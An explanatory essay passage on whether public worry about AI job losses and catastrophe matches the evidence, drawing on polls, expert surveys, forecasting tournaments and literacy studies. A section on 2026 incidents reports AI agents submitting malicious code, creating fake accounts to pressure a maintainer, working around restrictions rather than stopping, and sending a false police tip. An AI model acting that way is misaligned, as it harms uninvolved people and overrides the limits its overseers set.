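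Meng and Chen examine whether studies that found no job losses could have detected them. If employers had cut an hour of employment for every hour AI saved, each hour of AI use would have eliminated about 0.36 hours of employment. When Meng and Chen recalculated one well-known null result, losses of up to 0.39 hours per hour of AI use were still compatible with the data, so the study could have missed cuts on that scale. The calculation assumes, among other things, that employers respond in the same way across occupations. But even those cuts would have eliminated only about 2% of work, which limits how large the losses could be so far.

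Employers may also be waiting for a recession before they lay off workers because of AI. Goldman's economists project that AI could displace one worker in 11, and they found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If employers are doing the same now, we shouldn't expect to see many of these layoffs until a recession.

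A made-up example shows how little a calm year should change someone's mind. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will eliminate a tenth of all jobs by 2046. She believes that figures like today's had an 80% chance of appearing if those losses are coming, and a 95% chance if they aren't. Her odds of 1.5 to 1 should fall to

1.5 × 0.80/0.95 ≈ 1.26

which is a probability of 56%. She would be wrong to ignore the figures, but she has no reason to stop worrying.

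The evidence gives people less reason to be certain about job losses than to worry about them. Pew's question doesn't measure how sure people are, but 71% is a lot of agreement on something that economic theory leaves open. Karger and colleagues note that standard models give no clear answer about employment in the short run and predict no lasting effect in the long run. The economists they surveyed mostly expected faster AI progress to mean fewer people in work, but were very unsure how many. Their combined forecasts for 2050 with rapid progress gave an 80% chance that labor force participation would be between roughly 45% and 65%, a range that runs from a slight rise to tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

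More expertise in AI wouldn't remove most of that uncertainty. Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differed mainly because of disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because of disagreement about how soon it would arrive. We should learn more from the next recession, particularly if companies lay off office workers and don't rehire them when business recovers. We should also learn from the participation rate in 2030, which the median economist forecast would be 61.5% if AI progress is slow and 59.3% if it is rapid.

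## Is worry about catastrophe in proportion to the evidence?

Nearly three in four Americans worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from September, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

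Asked to choose, 52% of the same people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that, in the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

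Monthly statistics track job losses, but AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, so we have no past events to compare people's worry with. We can check only how people rank their worries, how confident they are and whether their answers are consistent.

### Asking the public for a number

Quinnipiac's question, like YouGov's, doesn't show how likely people think the danger is. A few researchers have asked for a probability instead.

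In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults from an opt-in panel for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. But the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance at all. In a survey two months earlier that offered answers in words instead of numbers, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". It is hard to believe that two-thirds of the public thought this in April and that half saw at least a 15% chance in June. Other differences between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from asking people to write a percentage in a blank box.

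People tend to fill such a box with round numbers like 1, 5, 10 or 20, and many write 50. Some of those who write 50% mean that the event is as likely as heads on a coin toss. Others mean that it might happen or might not and they have no idea which, and a percentage scale gives them nowhere better to put that answer. Suppose 80 people out of 100 think the chance is 2%, while the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is

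0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%

although nobody thinks the chance is anywhere near 11.6%. The median stays at 2%, so it is the safer figure to quote. Careless answers also push the mean upwards, because someone who means 1% can overshoot by 99 points but can undershoot by only one.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example of an ambiguous answer of around 50%. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40–60% band for the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad. That band includes both people who were seriously alarmed and people who just didn't know. The audience also chose to attend, so it isn't typical of the public.

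The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of format when it surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. In a follow-up, respondents saw ten examples of odds, from a coin toss to the one in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, whereas odds remind them of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. The examples probably also lowered the answers, so the second figure is no more trustworthy than the first.

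People also seem to distinguish too little between disasters of very different severity. Rethink Priorities' 15% for extinction is nearly half of the 35% that LEAP's public participants gave for a far smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The two figures come from different samples and years and use different deadlines, but the comparison is another reason not to read the 15% as a considered belief.

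### What AI researchers say

Researchers have more practice with numbers, but they disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at leading AI venues. Each answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who got the most general version, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Experts' answers also depend on the wording. A narrower version, which specified humans' inability to control AI, had a higher median of 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

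Researchers disagree more than the median suggests. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will therefore get the impression of a consensus that researchers have never reached. Asking several chatbots doesn't provide independent opinions, as asking several experts would, because the models have probably all learned from the same human estimates. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

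A smaller survey helps to explain the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and got 111 replies (10%). The respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that we can switch off if it misbehaves, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but that others exaggerate it.

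Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better communication should start with such concepts. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so this correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts would make other experts more concerned.

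Individual estimates are even further apart. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Klainerman also cites a report that OpenAI's Marcus Williams put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The latest version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. It also reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, about three percentage points of which were due to AI.

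### Four months of argument

If experts disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long debate should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, with incentives both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. These were the median forecasts for AI:

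| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI than on any other threat. The format was partly to blame. Participants who discussed the results online complained of hasty notes and of waiting more than a week for a reply, and one suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

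People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases too, so part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may be a general difference in how dangerous they think the world is. Recruitment could also have widened the gap, since about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

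The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and a non-expert has no easy way to choose between them. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy, but only on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts knew more about AI but had no such record. Waiting to see whose forecasts prove accurate may not help much, because the most and least worried participants largely agreed about 45 nearer-term indicators and differed mainly about what would happen later.

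The superforecasters' figures are also out of date, so 0.38% is not a reliable guide to what they believe now. One team argued that a catastrophe on this scale would probably require AGI, and that many experts doubted current methods could produce it. The median superforecaster expected it to take until 2060 for an AI to pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it. By 2026, however, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks sooner than LEAP's experts did.

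A non-expert can still rely on the range of estimates. Even the lower estimate, 0.38%, is about one in 260, far above the one in 10 million that Price took from commercial flying as a rough ceiling on acceptable risk. Both groups' estimates are high enough to take the risk seriously, but neither supports the belief that catastrophe is likely.

### How experts rank the dangers

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people with trackable invitations, 20% completed the survey. The experts judged 24 risks over five years, first assuming business as usual and then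 assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average probability the experts gave to a catastrophic outcome for six of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
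| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing each other | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These numbers are much higher than the tournament's 0.35% for 2030, but "catastrophic" has a much broader meaning here. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. This definition includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold, since it did over $100 billion of damage.

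The percentages also can't simply be added up. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. If 18 risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were different names for the same few disasters, it could be little more than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The experts didn't estimate this combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

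The study is a better guide to how the risks rank than to how large they are. Its experts weren't proven forecasters, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they specialised in, which they may be especially worried about. Even the ranking is rough, and the order of dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power means little because their 95% intervals (17% to 26% and 12% to 25%) overlap heavily.

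With that caution, the public's ranking looks reasonable. Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and the experts also rank weapons and cyberattacks a little above AI pursuing its own goals. When experts could pick up to three top concerns, more chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%) than anything else. The order might reverse for extinction alone, because people who misuse AI usually want to survive, while an AI system might not need any humans to be alive. But Quinnipiac asked about "harm to humanity", which covers far more than extinction.

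The public also gives protecting jobs about the same priority as preventing catastrophe. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on an October poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Delphi experts might agree, since they gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with precautions, slightly higher than the chance they gave for AI pursuing its own goals.

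The experts' worries don't perfectly match their estimates. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the relevant specialism, or that the severity scale didn't measure something the experts care about. Both explanations could also apply to the public.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

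By late 2026, worried people could point to things that AI agents had actually done. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were switched off for the test, so ordinary users wouldn't have encountered it in this state.

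Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Usually it had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, which Fortune reported in October, a smaller Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police objected that it took two months to detect and report the tip.

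How much should this change someone's estimate? As with an expert's warning, the odds of catastrophe should be multiplied by

P(incidents | catastrophe is coming) / P(incidents | it isn't)

Incidents like these can happen even if AI turns out fine, because new technologies usually go wrong in testing, and an agent can get round a restriction to finish its task without any wish to escape human control. If the incidents had at least an even chance of happening in a world where AI turns out fine, they can be at most twice as likely in a world where it leads to catastrophe, since no probability exceeds 1. Seeing them should therefore at most double a person's odds of catastrophe, so someone who started at 2% should end up no higher than about 4%.

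Someone who was sure that AI would never do such things gave these incidents a probability close to zero, so they should come as a shock. In Field's survey, 37% of experts agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. The incidents are evidence against a confident version of the first belief, since the agents did harmful things that nobody had asked for. They are less relevant to the second, because people did stop the agents once they noticed. But the delay in Philadelphia matters, since nobody can switch off a system for doing something they haven't noticed.

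In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, and many would presumably profit from a release, so their warnings are more credible than those of someone with a product to promote.

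A model can be too dangerous to release for reasons far short of extinction, such as helping criminals break into hospitals' computers. Colleagues who have seen the same test results are also not independent sources of evidence. Holding a model back suggests that a company can restrain itself, although Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The report should raise a person's estimate of the chance of serious harm from AI in the next few years more than their estimate of the chance of extinction.

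### Too little, too much, or the right amount with little priority?

One argument that people worry too little about AI is that they rate the risk as high but worry little about it, though this argument is weaker than it looks. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 15%, but 68% of people worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life. Few people would board a plane that had a 15% chance of crashing. However, the 15% was probably an artefact of the percentage scale. Price makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on what the public believes. He says that with so much at stake, people who dismiss the danger bear the burden of proof, and he doubts that the experts among them have met it.

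This criticism fits some of the public well on the test of confidence. The 13% who saw no chance of extinction were claiming complete certainty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that only 7 of 163 forecasters (4%) in the Persuasion Tournament saw no chance of extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined people's reasons for rejecting a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Many thought other problems were more important or more urgent, which is a defensible judgment. Others said that AI would stay under our control (9%) or wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm (5%), and those claims are much harder to defend after the incidents of 2026. The criticism has less support on the test of ordering, because most Americans already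 rate human control of AI among the government's most important tasks on AI.

Those who think the public worries too much can cite the superforecasters, the 43% of Field's experts who call the risks overstated, and the estimate of 1 in 15 million that people give when they answer in odds. They also share *Nature*'s objection that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* give discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to labour rights as examples.

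The polls don't suggest that this distraction is severe, since people rank misuse above autonomous AI, and job losses level with loss of control, rather than putting rogue machines first. Attention could still be crowded out among politicians or researchers, but these polls are poor evidence that it has happened among the public. The view that people worry too much also can't justify having no concern at all. That would require confidence that the risk is far below even the superforecasters' 0.38%, and nobody has the evidence for that. The view is a fair criticism of people who are certain of doom. Someone who hears that an OpenAI researcher said 70% and treats it as established fact is as overconfident as someone who says zero, but Quinnipiac's poll can't show how many such people there are.

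The remaining view is that people have about the right attitude to AI risk but give it little priority. Their policy preferences are fairly moderate. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it. It is also sensible not to dwell on a danger one can't do much about. Most people want governments to prevent nuclear war but rarely think about it. If they treat AI the same way, that would explain why 73% of Americans say they are concerned when asked, while only 9% of Britons in 2024 named AI without a prompt as a likely cause of extinction.

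This position fits the ordering best. People can also rank safety above competing goals, at least when they don't have to give anything up. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China, compared with eight in ten for human control. It is harder to judge whether the public's confidence is reasonable, because these polls didn't ask people how sure they were. The low priority people give the problem is also harmless only if someone else is dealing with it, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. To find out how much people would give up for safety, a pollster would have to ask about a specific trade-off, such as whether they would accept a two-year delay in new medicines to make AI safer.

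## Does using or understanding AI make people less worried?

Americans know more about AI and use it more than they did two years ago, but they don't like it more. Gallup found that 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good still rose between 2025 and 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew reworded that question between the two surveys, but its question about ChatGPT kept the same wording from 2023 to 2025, and the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%.

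Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland before ChatGPT's launch and about 1,500 after it. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, they report that acceptance of AI fell as the technology spread.

Within a single survey, though, people who use AI are usually more favourable to it than people who don't. Across the whole population, worry seems to have grown as more people have tried AI. These two patterns are compatible, and neither shows how using AI affects a person's level of worry.

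### How worry can rise while users stay calmer

Imagine a town of 100 adults, surveyed twice.

| | Users who are worried | Non-users who are worried | Everyone who is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 45 of 100 |
| Year 2 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 55 of 100 |

AI users were less worried than non-users in both years, but overall worry rose even as a larger share of people used AI. If each group had stayed as worried as it was in Year 1, the growth in use would have lowered overall worry to 37.5. Either using AI did not reduce worry, or something else increased worry by more than use reduced it.

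Comparing this year's users with last year's doesn't settle whether using AI makes people less worried, because the two groups are not the same people. Suppose nobody in the town changes their mind, but 30 non-users, 15 of them worried, start using chatbots. Now 20 of the 50 users are worried. The share of users who are worried has risen from 25% to 40%, but the number of worried people in the town is still 45.

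"Exposure to AI" can also mean choosing to use a chatbot, having AI imposed by an employer or a company, or learning how the technology works. A courier whose routes and pay are set by an algorithm has a lot of contact with AI, but may never have used a chatbot or learned how the algorithm makes its decisions.

### What users and non-users expect

The Annenberg Public Policy Center groups its respondents by how often they used AI in the past month: never (non-users), once to a few times (light users), and many times or almost every day (heavy users). The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. The centre asked about medical research, government services and China in February and March 2026, and about the other topics in June and July.

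| Expected to be negative | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Medical research | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| Government services | 40% | 33% | 24% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| US competition with China | 37% | 43% | 45% |

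The 25-point gap on the overall question has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But even among heavy users, as many expected AI to have a negative effect on the country as a positive one (29% each).

People who use AI almost every day are just as likely as people who never use it to think it will be bad for jobs and privacy. Heavy users do expect less severe harm to jobs, with 26% choosing "very negative" compared with 41% of non-users. Heavy users appear more pessimistic about China because they are more likely to give an opinion. Among people who gave one, about 62% of both groups expected a negative effect.

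Many people evidently find AI both useful and worrying. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users think chatbots make them more productive. In the same survey, 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years and only 16% expected it to be good.

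Those could be different people, because 30% and 40% add up to less than 100%. But in the British survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), where 93% of participants used generative AI, people were more positive about what it can do than about its impact.

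### Most non-users don't want it

People who already like AI are more likely to try it, so users would be less worried than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. The technology news site The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's data that 60% of American adults who don't use chatbots give a lack of interest as their reason, rather than a lack of access or skill.

Researchers can adjust for some of the differences between users and non-users. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024 how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, from faked recordings in an election to robots shaped like furry kittens teaching children to read. After adjustment, people who had used a tool like ChatGPT were 0.26 points less worried on a scale from 1 to 7 than people who hadn't. The factors adjusted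 for included gender, education, religiosity, trust in science and how much freedom people thought Silicon Valley should have.

A quarter of a point is small, about the same as the gap between women and men. The same users were 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI further. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because averages of eight questions vary less than answers to one, but they suggest that users differ from non-users more in how much they support AI than in how much they fear it. The adjustments also don't remove self-selection, because they can't account for a person's curiosity or for a friend who showed them something impressive. A single survey also can't show whether the use or the attitude came first.

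Two rounds of Annenberg interviews in 2026 don't show whether using AI calms people or avoiding it alarms them. Between the rounds, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users, but fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. These shifts are small enough to be due to chance. The groups also changed, as the share of adults who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If some worried light users gave up on AI, the remaining light users would look calmer and the non-users more alarmed, even if nobody had changed their mind.

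The centre interviewed most participants both times, so it could compare those who started using AI between the surveys with those who didn't. That would be better evidence than comparing the overall results of the two surveys, but it wouldn't prove that using AI makes people less worried, since someone may start using a chatbot because they already feel more positive about it.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

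Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding at random who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults of working age. Everyone had to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards they asked everyone about AI, their jobs and their politics. The median participant finished the whole study in about 28 minutes.

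People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to expect a machine, or a more tech-savvy person, to replace them at work. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and less supportive of government limits. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

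People were randomly assigned to the groups, and the ChatGPT group still ended up more favourable, so self-selection is not the only explanation. Some people may have ignored their instructions, which would have made the measured difference smaller than the true one.

The ChatGPT group also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to do well out of AI start to worry about those who won't, but they came up with this explanation after making their original predictions. A change in political identity after half an hour with a chatbot is surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

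The more favourable view of AI is easier to believe, but participants answered the questions in the same session as the tasks, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. They all already had ChatGPT accounts, so the experiment can't show how people who refuse to use AI would react. ChatGPT was also still a novelty in 2023, and watching it tidy up an email was unlike watching an AI agent finish a day's work in 2026. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

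### AI that people didn't choose

The participants in that experiment controlled the tool, because they could see what it wrote and throw it away. People have much less control when a company uses AI to screen their job application or answer their complaint. Slovic's research on dread suggests that control matters a good deal to how risky something feels.

Surveys measure this sort of contact with AI poorly, because people who say they never use AI may encounter it every day. Pew found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries above search results and that another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

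*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) cites an earlier study in which customers refused a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if someone explained what the algorithm was for. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) cites studies finding that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than a human, and that their reaction depended on whether the decision went their way. A man whose bank's algorithm rejects his loan will probably feel that he has learned whether algorithms lend more fairly than bank managers do, although he has learned something about that bank and almost nothing about the wider question.

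The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that familiarity with AI makes workers see the threat to jobs as a personal one, but Annenberg's data from early 2026 show no clear trend among people with jobs. The share who were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI was about 46% for non-users, 39% for light users and 42% for heavy users. When people without jobs are included, heavy users were more worried than non-users (31% compared with 26%), but 43% of the non-users weren't working and so had no job to worry about. The lack of a clear trend fits the British experiment's finding that using ChatGPT left people's fears for their own jobs unchanged.

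### Does knowing how AI works help?

AI literacy means what someone knows about AI, as measured by a test. Gallup's 70% instead measures how knowledgeable people say they are. Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully and colleagues asked four groups, and between 64% and 74% of each expected this. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher literacy.

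In seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who scored lower on tests of AI literacy were more willing to use AI or let it do things for them. The researchers attribute this to AI seeming magical to people who don't know how it works. For example, someone who thinks a machine needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes are funny will be amazed when it succeeds, while someone who knows about pattern matching will be less impressed. Consistent with this explanation, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, with people with higher literacy more willing to use AI.

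People can be willing to use AI and still worry about it. In one study, Tully and colleagues tested 1,000 people's knowledge of AI with 17 questions and asked whether they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete or make them lose their humanity. People who knew less were more afraid and thought AI less capable, yet they were slightly keener to use it. Because a person can be both frightened of AI and fascinated by it, the number of people using chatbots is a poor guide to how many are worried.

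The link between knowledge and fear was weak, however. Each extra correct answer went with a drop of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale of fear. The share of the variation in fear that literacy accounts for follows from the paper's test statistic (t = −3.56, with 998 degrees of freedom):

t² / (t² + 998) = 12.7 / 1,010.7 ≈ 1.3%

Nearly all the differences in how afraid people were had nothing to do with their scores.

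Inouzhe Valdes has challenged part of the finding on willingness to use AI. In one of the seven studies, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and Tully and colleagues averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the overall result and then analyzed the tools separately. Lower AI literacy was strongly linked to use of image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool was 50% for people with very low literacy and 82% for those with very high literacy. For writing assistants like ChatGPT, the figures were only 27% and 35%, and whether the link was statistically significant depended on which other factors the analysis adjusted for. People with low literacy had therefore tried more kinds of AI tool, but it isn't clear that they used chatbots more.

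Careless answers could explain part of this. Someone who clicks at random gets few test questions right and, on average, lands in the middle of every scale. Each of the less common tools had never been used by 65% to 78% of people, so a random clicker would appear to use them more than most people do. The distortion would be smaller for ChatGPT, which many people used. In Tully and colleagues' study of 234 students, 42% failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, although excluding them didn't change whether the result was statistically significant. The online studies screened out people who failed such checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain everything.

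Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI. But they measured expertise by things like AI job titles and programming activity, which are weak evidence of what an ordinary citizen knows. Adjusting for a country's income, education and life expectancy shrank the relationship by about 40%.

How worried people are also depends on which aspects of AI they know about. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can be more concerned about particular risks. Among Field's experts, those who knew least about safety research were the least worried. An AI literacy course on how language models predict the next word might well make someone less afraid of robots with feelings, but one on how those models have behaved in safety tests could make them more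 worried.

Experiments that randomly assign people to learn something about AI have so far mostly examined how they treat a chatbot's answers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some participants a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views, and the warning helped them resist. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested notices that point out risks during a chat. Participants became less inclined to think the chatbot's answers were correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. When the researchers later asked 45 of them about chats without the notices, 27 described being more careful or less trusting, 13 said they had kept the attitude they started with, and five reported no lasting change.

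People can evidently learn to check an answer more carefully without changing their view of AI as a whole. It is unclear whether their judgment improved, because the researchers measured how correct people thought the answers were, not how correct they were. Someone who doubts right and wrong answers equally is no better calibrated than someone who believes everything.

### Liking a thing and judging it safe

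People tend to think that things they like have large benefits and small risks, and the reverse for things they dislike. Psychologists, including Slovic, call this the affect heuristic. People judge how dangerous something is by their general feeling about it instead of working out the danger. But many risky things, such as surgery, are also very beneficial, so a large benefit is no reason to think a risk is small.

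The British experiment looks like a case of this. Someone spends half an hour getting useful help with an email and then becomes less likely to think that AI threatens humanity, although the email has no obvious bearing on that question.

Surveys also show signs of this. Among Annenberg's respondents, 72% of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Few of them can have learned this from using a chatbot. General liking for AI probably explains some of the gap, though part of it exists because 23% of non-users weren't sure, and heavy users have also heard much more about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about AI that has experiences of its own, which, as far as anyone knows, nobody has used. Members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to think such systems would be more dangerous than other AI. The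 survey found no significant link of this kind among AI researchers.

The affect heuristic can't explain everything, though, because heavy users were no less likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. If good feelings spread to every judgment, heavy users should have been less likely to expect those harms too.

### What a useful chatbot is evidence of

As with news, a good experience should lower someone's estimate of a risk only if it was more likely in a world where the risk is low. Take the risk that AI will put a large part of the workforce out of work. AI that could do that would presumably be able to write a decent email first, and so would AI that never gets much further. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 20%, and thinks she had a 95% chance of finding today's chatbots useful if the job losses are coming and an 80% chance if they aren't. Her odds of 0.25 should become

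0.25 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 0.30

which is a probability of about 23%. The numbers are invented, but the direction is hard to avoid. Finding that AI is good at her work is a reason for her to worry slightly more about her job, even if it is also a reason to like AI.

Everyday use is even weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because an AI system that is helpful in ordinary use may behave quite differently without its safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 did so in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and even millions of ordinary chats would not have revealed this.

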